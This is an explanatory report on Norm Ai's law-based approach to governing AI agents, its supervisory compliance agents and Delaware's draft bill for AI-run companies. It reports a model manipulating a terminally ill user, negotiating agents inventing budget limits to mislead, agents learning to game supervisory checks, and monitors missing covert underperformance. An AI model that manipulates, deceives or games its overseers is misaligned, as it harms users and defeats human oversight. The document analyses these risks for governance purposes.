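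Lawyers have dealt with incomplete instructions for centuries, because the people who write contracts and laws can't foresee every case. One solution is to use standards as well as rules. A limit of 60 miles an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard. The standard covers fog, ice and a child near the road without listing them. Courts have made its meaning clearer by applying it to thousands of accidents. Lawyers also have methods for interpreting unclear words, such as reading a clause in light of the whole contract.

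Nay then argues that AI can learn all this from legal records. A court opinion typically sets out what somebody did, the standard that applied and whether the person met it, much like the labelled examples developers use to train AI. Where no court has ruled, legal experts can give an opinion.

In Nay's scheme, contracts and standards help an agent understand the person it works for, and public law, such as statutes and regulations, protects everyone else. For example, a client may want the highest return, but insider trading law limits how the agent may pursue it.

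Nay argues that law is a more legitimate source of values for AI than the alternatives. Developers could instead use surveys, people hired to label situations as ethical or unethical, or their own beliefs, but he objects that none of these has an authoritative way to combine people's conflicting preferences. He calls law "the most democratic encapsulation of the attitudes, norms and values of the governed". He told AI and the Future of Law that law could serve as a "democratically determined database" of what AI should and shouldn't do.

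Some of this law is only loosely democratic. Unelected officials write the SEC's rules, and judges developed much of the law on fiduciary duty. Elected legislatures can overrule both, so the law still has a better claim to public consent than a software company's policy. Nay concedes that law partly reflects who held political power in the past, and his paper covers only American law.

### Fiduciary duty

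A fiduciary must put another person's interests first, as lawyers and investment advisers must for their clients. Suppose a client tells an AI adviser to "get me the best return". The agent might take this literally and put her pension into one very risky share. Her bank could add a rule against that, but the agent might then choose a safe fund with high fees that go to the bank. A fiduciary must find out what the client needs, tell her about conflicts of interest and give advice that serves her, so this one standard covers both failures and many others that nobody has thought of.

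In *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023), Nay used thousands of labels built from US court opinions to test whether language models understood this standard. He found that the models were "beginning to exhibit" an understanding of fiduciary obligations, and that more capable models did better. Current models are far more capable than those of January 2023, so they would probably do better.

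But an AI agent can understand a duty and still breach it, as a dishonest lawyer does. Recognising a breach in a court opinion is also easier than avoiding a breach in practice, because the judge has already picked out the facts that matter.

Aithos, which built a tool to test whether AI agents obey the law, looked at conduct instead. It tested twelve leading models in ten scenarios. In one, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 manipulated a terminally ill user into believing that a 30-year fixed annuity was the best place for their savings, even though their heirs would have inherited nothing. Aithos counted this as a breach of the EU's AI Act, and concluded in *No frontier model has acceptable levels of compliance* that the problem was general. Ten scenarios is a small sample, and OpenAI has since released newer models. Still, GPT-5.4 could almost certainly have explained what was wrong with that advice if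 asked.

### One agent checks another

Nay expects companies to use AI business agents for jobs such as marketing and customer service, and AI compliance agents to supervise them, according to *Norm Ai Partners With Stanford CodeX On Agentic AI Governance*. A business agent doesn't need good values under this arrangement, as long as a compliance agent stops its unlawful messages.

Norm Ai's *Supervisory AI* lists four actions its agents can take: halt a message, modify it, enrich it with a missing disclosure, or verify it against an official source. In an invented case, a retired client asks an investment firm's chat agent where to keep $200,000 she will need for a flat in about two years. The agent drafts a reply recommending the firm's own bond fund, and a supervisory agent checks the draft against securities rules and the firm's policies.

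| In the draft | What the supervisory agent finds | Action |
|---|---|---|
| "The fund charges 0.6% a year" | The figure matches the fund's documents | Verify and record the source |
| "You will earn 5% a year" | Nobody can promise this return | Modify to remove the promise |
| The recommendation of the firm's own fund | The firm earns the fees, and the draft doesn't mention it | Enrich with a disclosure of the conflict |
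| A 3% charge for leaving within three years | The client may need the money in two | Halt and alert compliance staff |

The first three problems have fairly clear answers. The fourth needs a person to decide, because the exit charge would cost the client $6,000 but "about two years" might mean four. A compliance officer could reject the recommendation or tell the agent to ask the client how firm the date is. Adding the disclosure doesn't settle this, since an adviser that admits its conflict can still give bad advice. The law firm Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) explains that brokers who make recommendations have duties covering disclosure, care and conflicts of interest, and that an AI tool that gives investment advice could trigger the requirement to register with the SEC.

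The number of cases that reach a person matters as much as the checker's accuracy. Norm Ai writes of business agents that take "millions of regulated actions per day". If a firm's agents took one million actions a day and the supervisory agent referred one in a thousand, compliance staff would have 1,000 cases a day to review. At ten minutes each, that would require about 21 full-time reviewers. Five reviewers would have less than two and a half minutes per case, so they would probably approve most of what they saw. Nay acknowledges that sending the subjective questions to people is a core challenge.

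The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, reminds firms in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that its rules are meant to be technology neutral and still apply to AI. According to Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI*, FINRA is also concerned that automated systems may in effect replace human supervisory review, and that firms may be unable to reconstruct what a system did. Norm Ai's product records each decision and the reasons for it, which should help with reconstruction. But the concern about replacing human review applies to supervisory agents too, and a firm that buys them still has to show that people are in charge.

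Norm Ai described a small prototype of this kind of supervision in *A Supervisory AI Agents Approach to Responsible Use of GenAI* (2025), a collaboration with Stanford's legal technology centre, CodeX. The prototype supervised a chat system that answered regulatory questions. One agent sent questions outside the system's subject to a lawyer, along with the AI's answer. Others ended the conversation if they detected an attack or personal data, and the screen showed whether a person or an AI had written each message. The prototype did not check whether ordinary answers were legally correct, which is the hardest part of supervising such a system. Norm Ai presented the prototype as a simple illustration.

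Better evidence supports the company's practice of splitting a legal question into small ones. *Same Question, Different Answers* (National Law Review, 2025) describes a study that ran each legal task 1,000 times on four models. On complex legal analysis, the models gave consistent answers between 17% and 61% of the time. On simpler versions with fewer and shorter parts, the range was 62% to 92%. The models are now old, but consistency still matters because a checker that gives different verdicts on the same message is of little use to a compliance officer.

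### Can an AI agent have legal intent?

Norm Ai launched its research group, the Legal AGI Lab, on 16 April 2026. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The company says in *Legal AGI Lab* (2026) that the group aims to build legal infrastructure that keeps AI agents in line with "democratically determined law". The seven works on the Lab's page about intent, *AI Agents are Becoming Intentional*, all date from 2023 to 2025, before the Lab launched.

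The Lab's most substantial new work on the subject is a white paper that Nay wrote with Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt University. Many legal questions depend on what someone intended. For example, a false statement is usually fraud only if the speaker meant to deceive or didn't care whether it was true. If a company's AI agent makes the statement and no employee knew about it, the victim may have trouble proving that anyone had the necessary intent.

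Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, reply that courts can't look inside a mind and have always inferred intent from conduct. In a 1954 Virginia case, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm claimed that he had been joking. The court held him to it because his behaviour had looked serious. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, by attributing employees' intentions to them. So a court could treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, and hold the people or company behind the agent responsible. Gervais and Nay don't want to make AI agents legal persons or punish them.

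They then ran two experiments to test whether agents behave in ways that courts take as signs of intent. In the first, an agent had to build a working server with a login system while the researchers' software broke things, for example by removing components it needed or corrupting its settings. Over 50 trials, the agent rarely just repeated a command that had failed, and it never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. It finished the job more often when all four kinds of failure struck together than when the problems were mild. Gervais and Nay think the worst conditions forced it to abandon its first approach and start again.

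That persistence is impressive, but it was shown in only one kind of programming task. Even if the agent switched goals in 5% of cases, it would have about an 8% chance of getting through 50 trials without switching. Sticking to a goal it was given is also fairly weak evidence of intent, since a chess program does that too.

In the second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. One had instructions to keep the cost down, stay flexible and obtain the source code, and the other to earn as much as possible and protect its intellectual property. Every negotiation ended in agreement, typically in under half the permitted rounds. Although nobody had told them to bluff, the agents consistently misled each other by making up budget ceilings and cost limits that were not in their instructions.

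This is the more useful result for a company that wants an agent to negotiate. American law generally allows a buyer to bluff about the most they will pay, but not to make a false statement of an important fact, and an invented budget ceiling could count as either. A supervisory agent couldn't detect from the messages alone that the ceiling was invented. It would need access to the real budget, just as the agent that checks advertisements needs the client's verified facts.

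Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, designed and ran both experiments and did the first evaluation of the results, with little human direction. Gervais and Nay treat this as further evidence of how independently AI agents can work, but it is also a good reason for someone else to repeat the experiments.

Norm Ai and Norm Law's engineers have separately developed an "intentionality score". *The Legal Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Nay, 2026) reports that experts rated models on qualities such as autonomy and persistence. The average rating rose from 7.39 for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, to 9.48 for its Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Nay doesn't give the scale, though it looks like a score out of ten. The comparison exaggerates how much scores rose over time, because Haiku was the smallest model of its generation and Opus is a larger type. A higher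 score doesn't mean better behaviour, since persistence makes an agent more dangerous if it is pursuing something illegal.

Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin start from the opposite view in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They argue that current AI agents don't have intentions as people do, and that courts should rely on objective standards, such as whether someone took reasonable care. In practice the two approaches often have the same result, since both make people or companies pay. The objective standard is probably simpler for a court, which could ask what precautions a company took against its agent lying without deciding what the agent meant. Either approach is harder to apply if nobody manages the company day to day, which is one difficulty with Delaware's plan for companies run by AI.

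Gervais and Nay also argue that a company may be reckless if it knows that agents can deceive people and still uses one in a risky field without adequate safeguards. Deliberately avoiding tests wouldn't excuse the company. The argument is sound, but Norm Ai sells safeguards and would benefit greatly if it were accepted.

The Lab is testing fiduciary behaviour too. Nay said on the podcast that it runs tests and simulations related to investment advice, overseen by securities lawyers and former SEC commissioners, but he gave no results. Other researchers are also at an early stage. The specialised measures in *Loyal Agent Evals*, a framework for testing whether agents serve their users, typically apply to only one to four scenarios each. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* proposes putting the fiduciary duty on the companies that develop and deploy agents. One advantage is that a company can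 pay damages.

### What law leaves out

In 1850 United States law required citizens to help catch people who had escaped from slavery, and an AI agent that took its values from the law of the time would have helped. Nay's best reply is that an agent might have done no better by learning from a survey of voters or the beliefs of a rich industrialist in 1850. Laws can also change, and Nay argues that improving them would matter even more if AI learned from them. This is a fair defence of law against any other single source of values, but developers could use more than one, by training an agent to obey the law and also to refuse to take part in cruelty that the law allows.

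Plenty of bad behaviour is legal. In most places, an agent can flatter a lonely person to keep them talking, or give away a friend's secret. An agent with no values except the law would have no reason to avoid either. Fiduciary duty would often prohibit such behaviour, but it covers only certain relationships, and most chatbot users are not in one.

Law also changes slowly. The European Union took more than three years to turn its proposed AI Act into law, and ChatGPT appeared in the meantime. Standards keep up with new technology better than detailed rules do. The fiduciary duty of American investment advisers, which rests on a 1940 statute, applies to advice from an AI agent without amendment.

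A bank can manage differences between countries' laws, since it already has to know which country's rules protect each client. Those differences pose a stranger problem for Nay's larger claim. If an agent's values come from the law, they change from country to country, and in some countries a dictator makes the law. Nay's appeal to democracy gives him a reason to reject a dictator's laws, but that reason depends on democracy rather than on law alone, and the agent needs some way other than the law to recognise democracy.

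AI could also make the law a less reliable record of what people want, if companies use AI agents to shape the laws that other AI agents learn from. Nay studied AI's potential as a corporate lobbyist in a January 2023 paper, *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*.

### Loopholes and shared blind spots

People have always found ways to follow the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. Tax advisers do this professionally, and a very capable AI agent might be better at it than they are. Nay proposes training agents on standards and on the purposes behind rules. This should help, but an agent would still have to predict, before acting, what a court would later decide the standard required.

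An AI agent can also learn to game the checks. Suppose a firm trains its sales agent to avoid having its messages halted. The agent could learn to write honestly, or it could learn which misleading phrases the supervisory agent lets through, which would be similar to what the robot hand did with the camera. The firm can reduce this risk by keeping the supervisory agent's verdicts out of the sales agent's training and by having people read a sample of the messages that passed.

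A checker may also make the same mistakes as the agent it checks. Suppose that an agent sends 50 messages that break a rule (the figures are invented). If the checker catches 90% of violations, as it normally does, five get through. But if 20 of the 50 come from a misreading of the rule that both agents share, perhaps because they run on the same language model, the checker passes all 20. It also misses three of the other 30, so 23 get through.

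Using models from two different developers should make shared mistakes less common. Norm Ai's supervisory agents also work from questions that legal engineers wrote, so they don't depend entirely on the model's interpretation of the law. But if the legal engineers misread a regulation, the mistake could reach every client that uses the same base layer, while a compliance officer's mistake affects one firm. A second legal engineer's review is therefore more valuable for the base layer than for a single client's document.

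AI monitors do miss misconduct in practice, as OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026).

### Law-following AI

In *Law-Following AI*, legal scholars O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) make the more modest proposal that developers design AI agents to obey human laws. They worry that agents could do things that would be illegal if a person did them. For example, a criminal who needs an accountant's help has to find a dishonest one, but could instead use an AI agent that does whatever its user wants. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that agents should obey the law even when instructed to break it, and that governments should verify that they do before giving them official power.

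Nay mainly uses law to work out what people want, while O'Keefe and colleagues use it to limit what an agent will do for anyone. Their version is easier to defend because law doesn't have to be a good summary of human values, as long as an agent that obeys the law is usually safer than one that ignores it.

O'Keefe had already narrowed the idea in 2022, explaining in a discussion of his article *Law-Following AI 1* that he wanted AI to follow a defined set of laws, not every law. This avoids absurd results from obsolete or trivial laws, but somebody has to choose the set. If AI developers choose it, their own beliefs will influence the AI again, which Nay hoped to avoid.

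A critic in the same discussion argued that an AI that follows human preferences will comply with any obviously good law anyway. That is true only if the AI considers everyone's preferences. An agent that follows only its user's preferences will help a user who wants to commit fraud, even though the law is meant to protect the victim.

O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest that AI agents could have legal duties without becoming legal persons, whereas Gervais and Nay leave responsibility with people and companies. In *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), Hernandez Delgado finds a precedent in Spanish law, which recognises some entities that have no legal personality. She thinks the harder problem is technical, because developers don't know how to make an agent reliably internalise any constraint, legal or moral.

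Her objection also applies to Nay's theory. *Law Informs Code* is mainly about describing what people want, and Nay treats AI that seeks power or resists correction as a separate problem. Better legal knowledge would not make such an agent safe, and might help it avoid getting caught. A supervisory agent could still stop its unlawful messages if it checked every message. It would offer much less protection against an agent that could also move money or change files unchecked.

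## What is Norm Ai's part in Delaware's plan for companies run by AI?

Delaware is considering a new kind of company, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), that an AI agent would manage instead of a person. Norm Ai leads a partnership with the state to involve industry in the plan. The state wants to try AICs first in a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which officials can waive some of the usual rules. A Delaware corporate lawyer was the main drafter of the bill.

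### Why Delaware's company law matters elsewhere

A company can form in one US state and do all its business in others. Delaware has nearly 2.3 million registered businesses, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). When courts in other states decide whether a company's owners have to pay its debts, they generally apply the law of the state where the company formed. So a supplier in Ohio could end up dealing with an AIC under Delaware's rules, although nobody knows yet whether an Ohio court would fully respect the owner's protection from the AIC's debts.

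Delaware also has money at stake. Company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, according to the local news site Spotlight Delaware. Each AIC would pay an annual tax of $1,000, so even 10,000 of them would add only $10 million a year. The state would probably gain more from staying the first choice for new companies while Elon Musk and others attack its reputation.

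### From a resolution to a draft bill

In June 2025 the legislature passed a resolution directing the state's AI Commission to work with the Secretary of State to design a sandbox for AI agents. The governor signed it the next month, according to BillSponsor's *Delaware House Joint Resolution 7* (2025). The Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, thought an agent could perhaps buy a company but probably couldn't form one under existing law. She told the commission that "we have way more questions than any kind of answer", according to GovTech. The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) reported that she had set up a group to work out a structure by the end of the year.

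In April 2026, the billionaire Mark Cuban wrote on X that a state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a digital currency. Delaware Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to the sandbox project. The draft bill followed on 2 June. Norm Ai's founder and Delaware's Secretary of State presented the plan together in Fortune on 14 July, a week after the company announced its Series C (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*).

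### What the bill would allow

Each AIC would have exactly one owner, called its member. The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would let only Delaware companies and similar entities apply to the sandbox, so a person who wanted an AIC would first have to form another entity to own it, such as a limited liability company (LLC).

The applicant must describe the business, its risks and how it would shut down, and list the state rules it wants waived. A committee with ten voting members then normally has 30 days to decide. The Secretary of State chairs it, and the other voting members include the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of the state's Supreme Court, or their designees. The committee can't waive criminal or consumer protection law, and an agency can refuse to waive any rule it enforces. Each test could last up to 24 months, and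 the whole sandbox up to 30 months.

The agent could then run almost any lawful business except banking. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that the agent could sign contracts and file lawsuits. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez wrote that an AIC could sue at its agent's direction. But the draft allows only the owner to start a lawsuit to enforce the AIC's rights.

The draft also permits tests only with a "counterparty", which it defines as an entity, not an individual. Under that wording, an AIC could sell to a factory but not to someone shopping online. Quinn's example, a San Francisco shop called Andon Market that is managed by an AI agent, apparently couldn't take part. This limits the danger to consumers considerably, but a delivery van hired by an AIC could still hit a pedestrian, who would have received none of the warnings that counterparties get.

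Before it deals with a counterparty, an AIC must disclose who owns it, that the owner has protection from liability, and that Delaware doesn't endorse it. It must also give the test's end date and say where to complain. The agent must keep a signed record of everything it does, but no person has to approve its decisions. The owner must supply the capital. If the AIC loses its agent, the owner has to run the business until it appoints a new one, which it must do within 30 days.

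The draft also presumes that an agent intended the foreseeable consequences of its acts, much as Gervais and Nay want courts to infer intent from an agent's conduct. It presumes, too, that the agent knew anything it could work out from its training. A model trained on much of the internet could work out a great deal, so an AIC would find it hard to plead ignorance.

### A broken supply contract

Suppose an LLC forms an AIC to buy and resell industrial valves. The Secretary of State sets its minimum capital at $200,000, and the LLC puts in $300,000 in cash. The agent promises valves to a factory, then accepts more orders than its suppliers can fill. The valves never arrive, and the factory loses $900,000 in production. (All these figures are invented, and the draft itself sets no minimum amount.)

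The factory sues the AIC in the Court of Chancery, the Delaware business court that would hear all disputes over sandbox deals. The factory wins, but the AIC has only $300,000. The owner may have to pay the other $600,000, depending on what went wrong.

| What happened | What the LLC owes |
|---|---|
| The AIC had enough capital when it broke the contract, and the LLC did nothing wrong | Unclear, because two sections of the draft conflict |
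| The AIC was already short of capital | The missing capital, and possibly the rest of the loss |
| The LLC used the AIC to defraud customers | The rest of the loss |
| The LLC should have known that the AIC was trading outside its stated purpose | The rest of the loss |

The first row is probably the most common situation, and the draft handles it worst. To be "adequately capitalized", an AIC needs assets greater than its debts plus the minimum capital. After losing in court, this one would need more than $1.1 million, but it has $300,000. One section requires the owner to add whatever capital the AIC needs to stay adequately capitalized, and lets creditors enforce that duty. Read literally, this would make the LLC pay in another $800,000 or so, which is more than enough to cover the factory's loss.

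But another section protects the owner from the AIC's debts, "by way of contribution or otherwise", and tests the AIC's capital at the time of the broken contract. On that reading, the factory never gets its $600,000. An AIC would be a very different company under each reading, so the legislature should choose between them before anyone forms one.

Even the first reading helps the factory only if the LLC has money. The LLC must prove that it is adequately capitalized when it applies, but the draft sets no continuing test. The LLC's owners have limited liability too. Insurance could cover much of the gap, but the draft allows an AIC to buy it without requiring it.

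The factory might do no better against an ordinary LLC, whose owners don't normally pay its debts either. An AIC is safer to deal with in that it must have a minimum amount of capital, which an LLC need not, but it is worse in two other respects. Courts occasionally make an owner pay when an LLC was merely the owner's instrument, but under the draft that argument alone isn't enough if the AIC had enough capital. An AIC also has no human manager whom the factory could sue for personal misconduct. The factory could still sue the LLC for its own carelessness, for example in building an agent that accepts orders without checking the stock.

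### Stopping a company and seeing its records

The Secretary of State could suspend an AIC immediately, or order it to dissolve, if she had reasonable grounds to believe that its owner was breaking the law, going beyond the approved business or harming the state's interests. The owner could appeal to the committee she chairs, whose decision would be final. Creditors and the Attorney General could also ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC, for instance because it had too little capital. Every applicant has to swear that it can switch off its agent. If the valve company still owed the factory repairs when its test ended, the LLC would have to make them or find someone else to do so.

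Anyone could look up an AIC's name, owner and purpose, but the draft exempts the records that companies submit to the sandbox from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act. These include their applications, which describe the risks, and their reports of things that went wrong. Officials could share these records with other agencies, and the committee would have to publish a final report within six months of the last test.

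Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez wrote that the aim was to test AI commerce "in daylight", but during the trial officials would see far more than the public. Quinn considers this a big transparency question, and she is right. Companies have a fair claim to keep their trade secrets, but it is harder to justify hiding a report that an agent has taken orders it couldn't fill, because the next factory would want to know that.

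### What Norm Ai has agreed to do

According to Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, Norm Ai leads a public-private partnership that is developing "the framework for industry engagement with AICs". They didn't define that phrase, but it probably means recruiting companies and collecting their views on how the sandbox should work, since the article ends by inviting companies that build agents to help develop the framework.

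Other descriptions give Norm Ai a broader role. PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* reports that Norm Ai is developing the whole initiative in partnership with the Secretary of State's office. Norm Ai reprinted the article by Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez on its website and introduced it as announcing the company's "partnership with the state of Delaware proposing the AIC". The article's own wording is a better guide to the company's formal role than either description. Zeberkiewicz works at Richards, Layton & Finger, a Wilmington law firm, not at Norm Ai.

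No contract between Delaware and Norm Ai is public. It isn't known whether the state pays the company, whether other companies could compete for the role, or when the work began. The draft doesn't mention Norm Ai or give it any power over applications.

It is also unclear how much the company influenced the text. The presumption about intent fits Nay's research closely, and in 2023 he co-wrote an essay in the journal Science arguing that several states' laws don't clearly prevent an AI agent from running a company. But the legislature ordered the sandbox a year before the Fortune article, and Spotlight Delaware couldn't immediately determine whether any large company or lobbying group had asked for it.

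### The conflict of interest

Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, objects that the plan's co-authors are the official who would run the sandbox and the founder of the firm building it. This slightly overstates the role of Nay, Norm Ai's founder, because he co-wrote the article but, as far as is known, not the bill. The objection is still serious because Norm Ai sells supervisory agents, and a company with no human manager is an obvious customer for them.

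The draft requires an applicant to show that it has a sufficient plan to monitor its agent, and the committee can add further requirements. It doesn't require an AIC to buy AI supervision, but a busy agent could produce a log too long for any person to read. If Norm Ai helps decide what counts as good monitoring, it may well describe something close to its own product, even with the best intentions. It could also learn what the committee wants before its competitors do. The draft has no conflict-of-interest rule for the committee, though Delaware's general ethics laws may cover some of its members.

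Neither the state nor Norm Ai appears to have answered this objection directly. Their best reply would be that public officials would decide who gets in, the legislature has to approve the bill, and the trial would expire automatically. The state also needs advice from people who build agents, and Norm Ai has publicly invited other companies to take part. These are decent safeguards against Norm Ai choosing which companies get in, but they do less to stop it from shaping the requirements every applicant must meet. Publishing the agreement and any advice the company gives would help a lot.

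The wider case for AICs is that companies already use agents this way. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee that studied the sandbox, told a June meeting that Morgan Stanley was giving AI agents access to stock trading platforms. He said nobody was clearly accountable when such agents went wrong. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that an AIC would give injured parties a specific entity to sue for damages, and that without AICs, AI businesses will move offshore, beyond the reach of any court.

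A weakness of this argument is that Morgan Stanley is already a definite target, with far more money than an AIC would need to hold. Somebody running an anonymous agent from abroad is not a definite target, but is also the least likely to apply for a scheme that requires capital, disclosures and a named owner. The more convincing reason for a trial is the evidence it would produce. If the valve company and twenty others like it ran for two years, Delaware would know how often they broke contracts and whether their capital was enough before it made any permanent law.

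### The response so far

James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Meyer on 26 October 2026. He requested documents on safety assessments and industry's involvement, and warned that his investigation could lead to a federal law restricting states' AI initiatives, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). In the title of his news release, carried by Targeted News Service, Comer complains of a "Lack of Transparency".

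Comer argues that AICs would help their owners escape responsibility for reckless or harmful acts by AI. According to Le Fil IA's *Pas d'humain aux commandes* (2026), an AI-written French summary of an Ars Technica report, he also fears that companies are seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the firms they are supposed to control. His first argument is too broad, since the draft makes owners liable for fraud and requires more capital than an ordinary LLC needs. But it does apply to the factory's missing $600,000 if the courts read the draft in the owner's favour.

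Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, made a similar criticism in comments to the Financial Times. TechSpot reports that he found the protection for owners too generous and the justification for it underdeveloped. The criticism of the justification is hard to dispute. Limited liability encourages people to invest in businesses they don't run, but Delaware already offers it through the LLC, and supporters have yet to explain why owners who let software manage their company need more protection.

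Meyer's office told Ars Technica that it was reviewing Comer's letter. If the state hands over the documents, they may show what Norm Ai agreed to do and on what terms. But the inquiry may not continue under Robert Garcia, the California Democrat who is about to replace Comer as chairman. Garcia has so far been preparing investigations of President Trump's family and allies (Sprunt (2026), in *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records*).

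Quinn reported on 19 November that nobody had yet introduced the draft bill in the General Assembly. State Representative Cyndie Romer, who sits on the sandbox subcommittee, expects legislators to consider it in 2027. Because the bill creates a tax, it needs votes from three-fifths of all members of each chamber, or 25 of the 41 representatives and 13 of the 21 senators.
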